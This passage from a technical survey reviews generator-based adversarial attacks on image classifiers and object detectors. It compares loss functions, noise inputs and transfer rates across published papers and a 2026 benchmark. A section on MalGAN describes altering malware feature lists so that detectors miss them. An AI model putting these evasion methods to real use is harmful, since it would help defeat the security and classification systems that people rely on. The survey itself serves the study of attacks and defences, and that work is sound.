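| Loss | Fixed, from ResNet-50 | Generator, from ResNet-50 | Fixed, from VGG-19 | Generator, from VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 71.3% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 56.8% |
| Margin | 57.0% | 76.1% | 43.6% | 49.3% |
| Negative cross-entropy | 59.9% | 77.6% | 52.8% | 60.8% |
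| Relative cross-entropy | 61.5% | 74.1% | 50.7% | 60.1% |
| Least-likely class | 57.3% | 70.5% | 52.0% | 58.4% |
| Feature activation | 35.1% | 73.7% | 45.3% | 47.3% |

Weng and colleagues conclude that generators transfer better than a fixed perturbation. This holds for attacks trained on ResNet-50 with every loss, although the cosine loss brings the fixed perturbation within 2 points. For attacks trained on VGG-19, a fixed perturbation with the cosine loss beats every generator. Including VGG-16 inflates the VGG-19 averages because the two models are so similar, but excluding it widens the best fixed perturbation's lead over the best generator from 3.3 points to 5.9.

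The same attacks on ResNet-50 also faced versions of that classifier with defences they had not seen in training. Averaged over the six losses, the fooling rates were:

| Defence | Fixed | Generator |
|---|---|---|
| A purifier network that cleans the picture first | 26.2% | 24.5% |
| Adversarial training, mildest L2 setting | 23.5% | 35.1% |
| Adversarial training, stronger L∞ setting | 11.8% | 11.9% |
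| Training on pictures repainted in other styles | 39.3% | 53.2% |
| Training on repainted and ordinary pictures | 58.3% | 72.3% |
| AugMix, training on mixtures of altered copies | 52.3% | 63.7% |

Weng and colleagues single out the two defences based on repainted pictures as the ones where the generator did better than the fixed perturbation. But the generator also led by 11 to 12 points against AugMix and the mildest adversarial training. Neither method had much effect against the stronger adversarial training.

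The ranking of the losses also changed against the purifier. Feature activation had transferred poorly as a fixed perturbation, but here it had the highest fooling rates, 46.5% for the fixed perturbation and 40.7% for the generator. No other loss exceeded 28%.

### How much the output depends on the picture

In Weng and colleagues' sample images, the perturbation depends somewhat on the input image. The generator drew different patterns over flat and textured areas, and when the target was "goose" it tended to put fine detail outside the main object. But they did not add one image's perturbation to another image, so it is unknown how much these differences contributed to the fooling rate.

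They also report that both methods kept high fooling rates on ResNet-50 with as few as 100 training pictures. A generator that relied on matching each perturbation closely to its picture would probably need more examples, so this hints that the perturbations largely share one pattern. It isn't clear how long they trained on the small sets, since five passes over 100 pictures would be only 25 updates.

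*Regional Homogeneity* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2019) measured the dependence directly in a much smaller network. Its module transforms the loss gradient for a picture and uses the signs of the result as the perturbation. The module divides the picture into regions, by default one per column of pixels, and has 12 weights plus two per region, or 610 for a picture 299 pixels wide.

Li and colleagues compared the parts of the module's internal signals that came from the input with the parts that hardly depended on it. After training on 5,000 or 45,000 pictures, the latter dominated and the output was nearly constant, whereas after training on four pictures the output still depended on the input. They attribute the near-constant output to underfitting, since a module this small can adapt to four pictures but not to thousands, and so learns one pattern that works on most of them. GAP's generators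 are far larger, so this explanation may not apply to them.

Once the module had settled on a pattern, Li and colleagues fed it zeros to obtain a single universal perturbation. With an L∞ limit of 16, they compared several ways to make such a perturbation, all with the same division into regions, by the increase in the error rate of an adversarially trained classifier:

| How they made the perturbation | Increase in error rate |
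|---|---|
| Random signs for each region | 14.0 points |
| Direct optimisation | 19.4 |
| Module trained on random noise | 19.3 |
| Module trained on the pictures' gradients | 24.6 |

Direct optimisation and the module trained on noise did equally well, so using a network didn't help by itself here. Training the module on real gradients did help, even though the final perturbation was the same for every picture. Li and colleagues attribute this to a better starting point, because the module initially passes the gradient through unchanged. An input can therefore improve training without making the finished attack specific to each picture, and the comparison by Weng and colleagues doesn't rule this out.

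Collapse to one pattern can also be a disadvantage. In *DynamicPAE*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a generator that takes in a scene and produces a patch to hide objects from a detector, a network that locates objects in a picture. When trained only to attack, the generator produced almost the same patch for every scene. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the random changes of position and appearance applied to the patch during training, which they say make the gradient so noisy that only the part common to all scenes remains.

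Their remedy was a second task, in which the generator also learns to reconstruct the area that the patch will cover. It can't do this without using its input, much as Baluja and Fischer's redrawing ATNs could not ignore the picture. The patches became visibly more varied, and the detectors' average precision fell further under attack (lower means a stronger attack):

| Detector | Attack task only | With reconstruction |
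|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5-s | 29.3% | 14.9% |
| YOLOv5-m | 42.0% | 26.4% |
| YOLOv8-n | 40.8% | 26.0% |
| YOLOv3-m | 8.2% | 6.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | 65.6% | 26.3% |

The extra task may also have improved training in other ways. It still lowered YOLOv5-s's precision from 16.0% to 9.7% without the random spatial changes, so noise from those changes is probably not the whole explanation. Even so, an image-conditioned generator may need a training objective that specifically rewards using the image.

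Feng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Generative Targeted Attacks with Pattern Injection*, changed the architecture instead. Part of each convolutional filter in their generator is a weighted mixture of several learned filters, with weights computed from the picture. Trained against ResNet-152 with an L∞ limit of 16, the generator made six other classifiers choose the target class 65.4% of the time on average, 5.3 points more than the best earlier attack. They found little gain from mixing more than four filters. The generator also uses a stored summary of the target class's appearance, and they don't report a version without the picture-dependent filters, so the filters' share of the improvement is unknown.

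The closest evidence for noise-driven generators comes from Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues' *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025). They trained GAP's generator against surrogates trained on web images, each recognising a single class, and then attacked ImageNet classifiers. The classifiers' accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points with a fixed noise input and 13.9 points with freshly sampled noise. For a version of the generator with about half as many weights, the drops were 14.3 and 20.5 points.

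Hayes and Danezis found no such benefit from fresh noise, but they tested on the classifiers used in training. Varying the noise may make a generator less likely to exploit quirks of its surrogates, which would matter only when the attack is transferred to other classifiers. Jalwana and colleagues give one average per setting and no comparison with an image-conditioned generator, so we don't know how a noise-driven generator would have ranked in the experiment by Weng and colleagues.

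## Generators that take both an image and noise

A generator G(x, z) that takes both an image x and random noise z could fit its perturbation to the image and still produce a different perturbation for each z. If the first attempt failed, an attacker could draw another z and try again.

Hu and Tan (2017), in *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*, use this design in MalGAN, which alters descriptions of malicious programs so that a detector misses them. In *Adversarial Example Games* (AEG), Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020) train a generator against a classifier that keeps learning. The Attentive-Diversity Attack (ADA), which Kim, Hong and Yoon (2022) introduced in *Diverse Generative Perturbations on Attention Space for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, tries to make each z distract the classifier in a different way. The noise enters each generator at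 a different point:

| System | Inputs | Where the noise enters | What rewards using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalGAN | 160 yes-or-no program features and 10 uniform random numbers | First layer, beside the features | Nothing |
| AEG | A picture, its correct label and a random choice among ten categories | Decoder, after an encoder has compressed the picture | Only the changing classifier |
| ADA | A picture and 16 normally distributed random numbers | Input of each of the three encoding blocks | A diversity loss |

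### Why the noise is easy to ignore

The averaging argument for UANs also applies here, to each image separately. A mixed generator that ignores z can still produce a different perturbation for each image, so using the noise does little to lower a fooling loss.

Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, treat the attacks on a picture as a probability distribution p over perturbations. To keep p from shrinking to a single point, they add the entropy H(p), which is larger when p is more spread out:

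$$\max_p\ \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p}\big[L(f(x+\delta),y)\big]+\lambda H(p)$$

Suppose there are only two perturbations, with classifier losses of 3 and 2. Without the entropy term, the best p assigns all its probability to the first. With λ = 1, the best probabilities are proportional to e³ and e², so p assigns 73% to the first and 27% to the second.

One of the three versions of Dong and colleagues' method uses a generator that takes an image and uniform noise. Their figures on variety come from a different version, which fits a separate distribution to each image. That version's adversarial examples were 1.95 apart on average in L2 distance, compared with 1.56 for PGD from random starting points, at similar attack strength.

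GANs that translate one kind of picture into another show the same problem in practice. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity-Sensitive Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained one to turn label maps into photographs, and its output hardly changed with z. On a standard measure of perceptual difference, its variety score was 0.01. They then rewarded the generator for a high value of

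$$\frac{\|G(x,z_1)-G(x,z_2)\|}{\|z_1-z_2\|}$$

The division means that two nearly identical noise vectors don't have to give very different pictures. The variety score rose to 0.18, and the pictures became more realistic by a standard automatic measure. Giving the new term too much weight, however, made them much less realistic. *Mode Seeking Generative Adversarial Networks for Diverse Image Synthesis* (2019) also reports that such GANs often ignore their noise, and proposes a similar extra term.

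### MalGAN

MalGAN works on a list m of 160 binary features, each recording whether a program calls a particular operating-system function. The generator reads m and z together and outputs 160 numbers between 0 and 1, which it rounds. It may add features but never remove them, because a program could stop working without a function that it needs. With five features and invented numbers, one pass looks like this:

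| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program's features m | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generator's output o | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Output after rounding | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Altered features | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Rounding blocks gradients, so training uses the larger of m and o for each feature, which gives (1, 0.9, 0.3, 1, 0.6) here. The generator receives gradients only through the features that the program lacks.

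The real detector returns only labels, so Hu and Tan train a substitute detector to imitate it on benign programs and on the generator's latest output. AdvGAN's dynamic distillation later used the same idea. The generator minimises the average of log D, where D is the substitute's probability that the altered program is malicious.

Hu and Tan tested six kinds of detector on about 180,000 programs, of which roughly 30% were malware. These are the shares of malware in the test set that each detector caught, first when MalGAN and the detector had the same training data and then when they had separate data:

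| Detector | Same data, original | Same data, altered | Separate data, original | Separate data, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 95.38% | 0.19% | 94.95% | 0.80% |
| Decision tree | 93.98% | 0.16% | 91.97% | 2.11% |
| Logistic regression | 92.27% | 0.00% | 91.81% | 0.01% |
| Support vector machine | 93.13% | 0.00% | 92.78% | 0.00% |
| Neural network | 94.89% | 0.00% | 94.40% | 0.00% |
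| Vote of all five | 95.64% | 0.00% | 94.45% | 0.00% |

MalGAN reached these striking rates with a loss that doesn't limit how many features the generator adds, whereas attacks on images usually have a perturbation budget. Hu and Tan don't report the number added, and they tested altered feature lists rather than working programs. Logistic regression adds up one weight per feature, so without a limit, the strongest attack on it adds every feature whose weight counts towards "benign". This attack is the same for every program, so it needs neither m nor z.

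Hu and Tan included the noise z so that one program could yield many adversarial examples, but they did not train the generator without it or measure how much the output varied. Rounding may hide the effect of z, since outputs of 0.91 and 0.84 both add the same feature.

Their retraining experiment suggests that the variety was limited. After they retrained the random forest on altered malware, it caught 100% of the altered programs, including those from the test set, so new noise vectors evidently did not get the generator past the updated detector. Retraining MalGAN brought the detection rate back to 0% within one pass through the data. They retrained both models in this way for ten rounds, with the same result each time.

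### Adversarial Example Games

MalGAN's noise has no clear job in its loss. In AEG the noise has a theoretical one, because the generator g plays against a classifier f that adapts to its attacks:

$$\max_g\min_{f\in F}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y,z}\big[\ell(f(g(x,y,z)),y)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

Here ℓ is the classifier's cross-entropy, y is the correct label, and F is a class of classifiers, such as all those with one architecture. The generator returns the altered picture, which must stay within the perturbation budget. The second term keeps f accurate on ordinary pictures, as a real target classifier would be.

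The minimum over F connects the objective to transfer. Without the second term, if g causes an average loss of at least 0.5 for the classifier in F with the lowest average loss, then every other classifier in F also has an average loss of at least 0.5, including ones the attacker has never seen.

A small example shows why g may need randomness. Suppose there are three one-pixel pictures, an 8 with brightness 0, a 3 with brightness 2 and an 8 with brightness 4, and the attacker can change each picture's brightness by at most 1.

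- Without noise, the best g moves the 3 to brightness 1 and the 8s to 1 and 3. The classifier has to guess at brightness 1 but knows that 3 means "8". Its lowest possible average loss is 0.46.
- With noise, g sends the 3 to brightness 1 half the time and to 3 otherwise. At either brightness, the picture is a 3 with probability one third. The classifier learns nothing from the pixel, and its lowest possible loss rises to 0.64.

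Bose and colleagues prove that the game has an equilibrium if F is convex and g can be any function within the budget. The proof uses noise as a coin toss, which lets one generator mix the strategies of two others. It doesn't cover neural networks. They also note that a generator without noise cannot reach an equilibrium in general. Linear classifiers with two classes are an exception, because the best attack on them shifts each class by a fixed amount towards the other. Hamm and Mehra had earlier set up a similar game with pure strategies, where neither player randomises.

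In the actual system, an encoder compresses the image and computes a probability for each of ten categories, one per class. The program randomly draws a category using these probabilities, and the decoder produces a perturbation from the category, the compressed image and the correct label. An image can therefore receive at most about ten different perturbations. The encoder could also give one category nearly all the probability, in which case the noise would have almost no effect.

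Bose and colleagues trained generators for CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of about 8 out of 255 and tested them on other architectures. The strongest per-image attack they compared, DI, randomly resizes and pads the picture before each gradient step. These error rates are averages over the four architectures not used in training:

| Architecture used in training | DI | AEG |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 81.1% | 88.9% |
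| DenseNet-121 | 65.9% | 91.4% |
| VGG-16 | 62.1% | 91.2% |
| Wide ResNet | 84.9% | 72.3%, or 90.7% in a revised version |

The Wide ResNet result, which appears only in the appendix, suggests that the method is sensitive to its settings, and the paper doesn't explain what the revision changed. AEG also loses its advantage on CIFAR-10 when the attacker knows the target's architecture and has all its training data, reaching 98.5% compared with 99.9% for DI. Against a public CIFAR-10 classifier with adversarial training, AEG raised the error rate from 12.9% to only 21.6%, though the best per-image attack raised it to only 17.2%.

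None of these experiments removes the noise z, so AEG's lead could come from training against a changing classifier, from using a generator at all, or from the noise. Bose and colleagues found that training the classifier on other adversarial examples, such as those from PGD, consistently gave the strongest attacks, which suggests that the classifier accounts for an important part of the gain.

### The Attentive-Diversity Attack

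ADA keeps its surrogate classifier fixed and uses a loss that directly rewards variety. The loss compares attention maps, which estimate how much each part of the image contributes to the classifier's score for the correct class. To compute a map, ADA weights each channel of the last convolutional layer's output F by the average gradient of that score with respect to the channel, then normalises the channels so that a few strong ones don't dominate.

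Write A₀ for the map of the original picture, and A₁ and A₂ for the maps of two adversarial versions made with z₁ and z₂. Training maximises

$$L_{\text{cls}}+10\,\|A_1-A_0\|+1000\,\frac{\|A_1-A_2\|}{\|z_1-z_2\|}$$

where L_cls is the classifier's cross-entropy on the adversarial picture. The last term adapts Yang and colleagues' ratio, with attention maps in place of generated pictures. NAG's diversity loss also compares responses to two perturbations, but NAG never shows the picture to its generator.

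Two random vectors of 16 normally distributed numbers are typically about 5.6 apart, so the weight of 1,000 amounts to an effective weight of about 180 on the distance between A₁ and A₂, which is still far above 10.

Kim and colleagues used an L∞ limit of 16 out of 255 and measured success against the combined prediction of several unseen classifiers. ADA beat the best of five per-image attacks by 1.2 to 11.1 points, depending on the surrogate. They then changed where the diversity loss measures distance, with Inception-ResNet v2 as the surrogate:

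| Diversity measured between | Success on unseen classifiers |
|---|---|
| Pixels | 74.8% |
| Classifier features | 82.5% |
| Attention maps | 85.9% |

Pixel diversity may help least because different pixels can affect a classifier in much the same way. But some of the gap may come from a poorly chosen weight, since these distances have different scales and Kim and colleagues don't mention adjusting the weight for each.

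They also varied the weight on the diversity loss from 0 to 10,000. Transfer was generally best at 1,000 and fell at 10,000. This is consistent with the averaging argument, which concerns success on the surrogate, because a perturbation that is slightly worse there may work better on other classifiers.

The improvement may not come only from variety. The diversity loss also pushes attention away from the original, as the middle term does, because if A₁ and A₂ are a distance d apart, at least one of them must be at least d/2 from A₀. The experiment tests the effect of the loss term, not of the noise, because the generator still receives z when the diversity weight is 0.

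Kim and colleagues' evidence that ADA's outputs vary is indirect. They trained classifiers on ADA's adversarial examples and then attacked those classifiers with four methods. Including the diversity loss raised accuracy by 2.6 to 5.1 points under attack and by 1.7 points on unaltered pictures. But they made the attacking examples against an undefended classifier, so the result is weak evidence of how well the retrained classifiers would resist attacks aimed at them. Their sample images also show one picture receiving several wrong labels.

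ADA did less well in the benchmark that Wang and colleagues published in 2026. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ADA averaged 44.1% over 13 classifiers and defences, while two generators without noise averaged 69.6% and 75.1%. Their losses also differ from ADA's, so noise may not explain the gap, but ADA's variety clearly didn't make up for its other weaknesses.

### Comparing generators with and without noise

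*Generalizable Adversarial Attacks with Latent Variable Perturbation Modeling* (Bose, Cianflone and Hamilton, 2019) compares generators with and without noise more directly. In the version with noise, an encoder takes the image x and outputs a mean μ(x) and a spread σ(x) for a short code. The code is μ(x) + σ(x)·z, where z is drawn from a normal distribution, and a decoder turns the code into a perturbation. The version without noise uses an ordinary encoder.

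On CIFAR-10, the version with noise did about 8% worse than per-image attacks, and the version without noise only about 3% worse, so noise seems to have reduced the success of a single attempt. The noisy version also has an extra loss term that pulls every code towards the same normal distribution, to stop the codes from collapsing to one value. That term may explain some of the drop in success, because the decoder receives only the code. If every image's code had exactly the same distribution, the code would carry no information about the image, and the generator would be driven by noise alone.

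*Adversarial Defense via Learning to Generate Diverse Attacks* (Jang et al., 2019) reports the opposite result, that a generator using randomness produces stronger and more varied perturbations. Its generator also works recursively instead of in one pass, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the randomness.

Noise can still help if the attacker can check the result and try again. Bose, Cianflone and Hamilton found that drawing a new noise code z after a failure significantly improved success on new inputs. How much this helps depends on whether the same images fail every time. Suppose two generators each succeed on 80% of first attempts. One produces the same output whatever z is, so it fails on the same 20% of images however often the attacker tries. The other has an independent 80% chance of success on every image with each new z, so five attempts raise its success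 rate to 99.97%.

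## Generators trained to fool classifiers they have not seen

By 2021, success against the classifier used in training no longer distinguished strong generators from weak ones. In *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, Nakka and Salzmann (2021) compared three image-conditioned generators that differed mainly in their loss functions. Each generator fooled the ImageNet classifiers used in its training on about 99% of images. Against other ImageNet classifiers, the generators' average fooling rates were 73.5%, 76.5% and 86.8%.

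Many attackers also need their examples to transfer, since an attacker who has the target's weights can simply run PGD. Baluja and Fischer's altered digits mostly failed to transfer, and researchers have since tried to improve transfer mainly by changing the loss.

### A loss that measures change

In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019) kept the main parts of GAP, an image-conditioned generator and a frozen surrogate, which they call a discriminator. Their generator outputs a complete image, and they clip any value that differs from the original by more than ε to the nearest limit. Clipping values individually prevents one large value from weakening all the others, which happens under GAP's scaling.

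They trained the generator to maximise a relativistic loss, the one that Weng and colleagues later included in their comparison as relative cross-entropy:

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{a'_y-a_y}}{\sum_k e^{a'_k-a_k}}$$

Here a and a′ are the surrogate's logits for the original and altered images, and y is the original label. With two classes, the loss is ln(1 + e^(m−m′)), where m and m′ are y's logit minus the other class's logit before and after the attack. Ordinary cross-entropy is ln(1 + e^(−m′)).

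This example uses three invented pictures of cats. In each, the attack lowers the cat logit by 1 and raises the dog logit by 1, so the cat logit's lead over the dog logit shrinks by 2. The gradients in the table are the sizes of the derivatives with respect to m′.

| Cat's lead, before and after | Cross-entropy | Its gradient | Relativistic loss | Its gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, then 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
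| 1, then −1 | 1.31 | 0.73 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| −1, then −3 | 3.05 | 0.95 | 2.13 | 0.88 |

Cross-entropy barely changes for the first picture, which the surrogate still classifies as a cat with high confidence. The relativistic loss is the same for all three pictures because it depends only on the change in the surrogate's output. This may help the attack transfer, since another classifier's decision boundary will be in a different place and a large shift is more likely to cross it.

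Naseer and colleagues argue that the relativistic gradient is larger even for pictures the surrogate already misclassifies. The last row is a counterexample, since the relativistic gradient there is 0.88 and the other is 0.95. In the two-class case, the relativistic gradient is larger only when the surrogate originally favoured y.

They tested the two losses by training generators on paintings to fool ResNet-152. The relativistic loss raised the fooling rate on four other classifiers by 7 to 9 percentage points, for example from 79.2% to 87.0% on VGG-16.

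### Training on paintings, comics and chest X-rays

The surrogate's own prediction can serve as y, so the training pictures need no labels and don't have to come from the target's training data. Naseer and colleagues trained generators on about 80,000 paintings, 50,000 comic pictures and 10,000 chest X-rays, then attacked ImageNet photographs. In their abstract, they report success rates as high as 99% at an L∞ limit of 10.

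Rates that high required a surrogate trained on ImageNet, so only the generator's training pictures were foreign. In a harder test, the surrogate was ChexNet, a network trained to diagnose pneumonia from X-rays, and the attacker had no ImageNet classifier at all. These are the fooling rates at the same limit:

| Perturbation | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, no generator | 23.6% | 18.1% | 17.1% |
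| Generator trained on X-rays | 40.8% | 22.0% | 20.5% |
| Generator trained on paintings | 47.1% | 31.5% | 29.0% |
| Generator trained on comics | 48.5% | 33.7% | 31.8% |

On ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, the X-ray generator did only about 4 points better than random noise. Raising the perturbation limit to 32 brought the comics generator to between 72% and 88%, but random noise then reached 40% to 61%. The perturbations transfer across domains, but when the surrogate also comes from another domain, they transfer much less well than the abstract suggests.

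### Pushing apart features in the middle layers

Both GAP's loss and the relativistic loss depend on the surrogate's final scores. Nakka and Salzmann ignore these scores and maximise the distance between the outputs of a chosen middle layer ℓ:

$$L=\|f_\ell(x)-f_\ell(\hat x)\|_2^2$$

where x̂ is the altered picture. If the layer returned just three numbers, (3, 0, 1) for the original and (0, 4, 1) for the altered picture, the loss would be 9 + 16 + 0 = 25. Nothing in it mentions a label. The attack relies on the later layers to turn the disturbed features into a wrong answer, and they nearly always do: the generator trained against VGG-16 fooled it on 99.3% of pictures, compared with 99.9% for GAP's loss.

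They chose the middle layers after visualising what the filters in several networks respond to. Filters near the input detect edges and colours, and disturbing them took larger perturbations. Filters near the output respond to whole objects and are specific to one network and task. Filters in the middle layers respond to textures that are similar across networks, so a perturbation that disrupts them in one network may well disrupt them in another.

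These are the average fooling rates on the four classifiers that each generator had not trained against, with ImageNet training pictures and a limit of 10:

| Surrogate | GAP | Relativistic | Middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 55.5% | 58.5% | 71.6% |
| SqueezeNet | 62.6% | 66.3% | 83.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.1% | 81.3% | 94.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.3% | 84.9% | 90.5% |
| Inception-v3 | 88.0% | 91.4% | 94.1% |

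The middle-layer loss did best with every surrogate, but the choice of surrogate mattered even more. GAP trained on Inception-v3 transferred 16 points better than the middle-layer generator trained on VGG-16. Part of this gap comes from the different sets of unseen targets, since a generator trained against Inception-v3 isn't tested on it as an unseen classifier.

Nakka and Salzmann also repeated the experiment with other training pictures. Averaged over all pairs of surrogate and target, including each surrogate attacked by its own generator, the fooling rates were:

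| Training pictures | GAP | Relativistic | Middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1.2 million | 78.5% | 81.1% | 89.4% |
| Comics, 40,000 | 76.9% | 80.5% | 90.8% |
| Paintings, 80,000 | 72.9% | 76.8% | 87.8% |
| Chest X-rays, 10,000 | 41.2% | 40.6% | 62.0% |

Training on comics worked as well as training on ImageNet, with a thirtieth as many pictures. In a separate test with SqueezeNet as the surrogate, all three losses levelled off at around 5,000 ImageNet pictures.

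The relativistic loss did rather poorly in this comparison, although crossing domains was supposed to be its particular strength. It gained about 4 points over GAP with comics and paintings and nothing with X-rays. When the surrogate was also an X-ray network, it averaged 50.0%, against 59.0% for GAP and 68.5% for the middle-layer loss. Nakka and Salzmann had their own method to promote, but they had no obvious reason to favour GAP over the relativistic loss.

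The middle-layer perturbations also transferred to object detectors. With a limit of 16, they cut the detectors' mean average precision from 62.7% to 9.3%, while perturbations trained with either of the older losses cut it to about 14.5%. The middle-layer attack was much less effective against adversarial training. It added only 3.3 points to the error rate of a ResNet-50 trained on PGD examples, less than the 5.8 points that GAP added.

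Nakka and Salzmann chose the layer by trying about five blocks in each surrogate and keeping the best. They found that the best block didn't depend on the target.

### One channel at a time

A distance summed over a whole layer can be large because one part of the layer changed a lot. Nakka and Alahi (2025), in *NAT*, found this happening in a VGG-16 layer with 512 channels, which they call neurons. The middle-layer generator strongly disrupted one channel and moderately disrupted a handful of others, while about 424 hardly changed. The disrupted channels all responded to circular textures, and the generator added nearly the same circular pattern to every picture.

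Their remedy is to train a separate generator for each channel j, with the loss

$$L_j=\|f_\ell^{\,j}(x)-f_\ell^{\,j}(\hat x)\|_2^2$$

In the example with three numbers, the loss for the second channel's generator would measure only the change from 0 to 4 and would be 16.

Nakka and Alahi trained all 512 generators briefly, on about 3% of the ImageNet training set. They ranked them by how well they transferred to DenseNet-121 and fully trained the best 40. At a limit of 10, with VGG-16 as the surrogate, the average fooling rates were:

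| Targets | Best earlier generator | NAT, one attempt | NAT, 10 attempts | NAT, 40 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 convolutional networks | 71.5% | 84.0% | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| 7 vision transformers | 18.9% | 25.0% | 44.9% | 53.5% |

A vision transformer splits a picture into patches and combines information across them, whereas VGG-16 slides small filters over the picture. Adversarial examples from generators trained against VGG-16 still transferred poorly to vision transformers.

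Apart from the extra selection, the first NAT column is a fair comparison with the earlier generators, which also got one attempt per picture. The later columns count a success if any of the attempts fools the target, so the attacker has to be able to check the target's output. Ten generators trained on different layers or surrogates would have been a fairer comparison for those columns. Still, the rise from 84.0% to 93.9% shows that the NAT generators fail on different pictures, which gives an attacker the variety that noise inputs were meant to provide.

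Another way to fool transformers is to use them as surrogates. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) introduces dSVA, which trains a generator against two transformers trained without labels, DINO and MAE. DINO was trained to represent different views of a picture consistently, so its features capture overall structure, while MAE was trained to fill in hidden patches, so its features hold more local texture.

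The dSVA loss lowers the cosine similarity between each transformer's features for the original and altered pictures. These features are the "keys" from DINO's second-to-last layer and the "queries" from MAE's. The attention mechanism compares keys with queries to determine which patches exchange information. In a later benchmark, dSVA averaged 58.5% over 13 targets.

### Matching the output of real target pictures

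Pushing features away from the original gives no control over the label they end up with. For targeted attacks, the method in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, called TTP, pulls the surrogate's output towards its output on real pictures of the target class. It measures the mismatch between two sets of probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, taken in both directions:

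$$L=\sum_j p_j\log\frac{p_j}{q_j}+\sum_j q_j\log\frac{q_j}{p_j}$$

where p comes from an altered picture and q from a real target picture. Suppose the surrogate gives a real fire truck 0.70 for "fire truck", 0.20 for "ambulance" and 0.10 for "bus". The probabilities are invented:

| Output on the altered picture | Cross-entropy for "fire truck" | TTP's divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.10, 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
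| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.36 | 0 |

Cross-entropy loss is lowest for the second output, where the surrogate's confidence in "truck" is higher than it was for the real truck. TTP's loss is lowest for the third, which also reproduces the real truck's slight resemblance to an ambulance. Extreme confidence may depend on quirks of one surrogate, while resemblances between classes are more likely to be shared by several models.

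The loss has two more terms. One applies the same divergence to rotated, cropped or recoloured copies of the training pictures. The other compares similarities within a batch, so that altered pictures relate to one another roughly as real target pictures do. TTP also slightly smooths the generator's output before limiting it.

With an L∞ limit of 16, these are the shares of pictures that an unseen classifier assigned to the target class, averaged over ten classes:

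| Surrogate and target | Best per-image attack tested | GAP | Relativistic | TTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 to ResNet-50 | 3.2% | 15.8% | 16.2% | 45.9% |
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | 11.2% | 47.9% | 54.3% | 68.7% |
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 19.4% | 71.7% | 73.6% | 81.6% |

The gain was largest for attacks from VGG-19, where the older losses transferred worst. In a harder test, with attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to a VGG-16 trained on restyled pictures, the divergence alone succeeded more than twice as often as GAP or the relativistic loss. Adding the copies raised the success rate much further.

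TTP doesn't need a surrogate trained with class labels, because softmax works on any list of features. A version trained with MoCo, a network that had learned from unlabelled pictures, transferred better than the older generators did with a labelled surrogate. Training with four ResNets at once raised the transfer rate on DenseNet-121 to 94.4%, but no version did well against classifiers that had undergone strong adversarial training.

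### Where generators stand in 2026

Most of these results come from the groups that proposed the methods, each using its own test conditions. Wang and colleagues tested more than a hundred transfer attacks on the same 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures, with an L∞ limit of 16 out of 255. The 13 targets were four convolutional networks, four transformers and five defences. The researchers counted any wrong label as a success, including mistakes the classifier would have made without the attack.

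Here are the five trained generators and, below them, five attacks that search afresh for each picture. The first three columns are averages within each group of targets:

| Attack | Convolutional | Transformers | Defences | All 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-layer loss, Nakka and Salzmann | 99.2% | 78.9% | 52.7% | 75.1% |
| Relativistic loss, Naseer and colleagues | 97.7% | 60.8% | 54.3% | 69.6% |
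| dSVA | 84.5% | 53.0% | 42.1% | 58.5% |
| GE-AdvGAN | 82.1% | 23.8% | 51.2% | 52.2% |
| ADA | 79.4% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 44.1% |
| I-FGSM | 46.9% | 12.3% | 24.6% | 27.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 62.2% | 22.8% | 31.5% | 38.3% |
| MEF | 95.0% | 81.6% | 60.3% | 77.5% |
| DRA | 96.0% | 82.0% | 82.3% | 86.4% |
| OPS | 99.0% | 94.8% | 82.0% | 91.2% |

The same table of generation-based attacks includes DiffAttack, which manipulates a diffusion model's internal variables, and a frequency-based method. They averaged 48.2% and 42.9%.

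I-FGSM repeats FGSM in small steps, and MI-FGSM adds momentum, which carries part of each step's direction over to the next. All five generators clearly outperform both methods. MEF searches for perturbations that still work when they are changed slightly. DRA first retrains the surrogate so that its gradients better reflect the data. OPS averages gradients over many randomly transformed and perturbed versions of the attack.

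Only five untargeted attacks in the benchmark scored higher than the middle-layer generator. The generator matched OPS on convolutional networks, so the best per-image attacks lead because they do better against transformers and defences. Against the adversarially trained classifier, OPS scored 60.9%. The middle-layer generator scored 41.1%, hardly more than the 39.7% of plain I-FGSM, which suggests that the classifier would have made most of those errors even without an attack.

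The ranking of the generators is less secure because they may not all have been trained against the same surrogate. The benchmark's default is ResNet-50, but the generator table doesn't list the surrogates, and dSVA is designed to train on transformers. ADA and GE-AdvGAN fooled VGG-16 about 20 points more often than ResNet-50, which would be odd if they had trained against ResNet-50. Transformer surrogates did not give dSVA a general advantage on transformers. It beat the middle-layer generator on the standard ViT, 56.3% to 53.5%, but lost on the other three transformers by 32 to 41 points.

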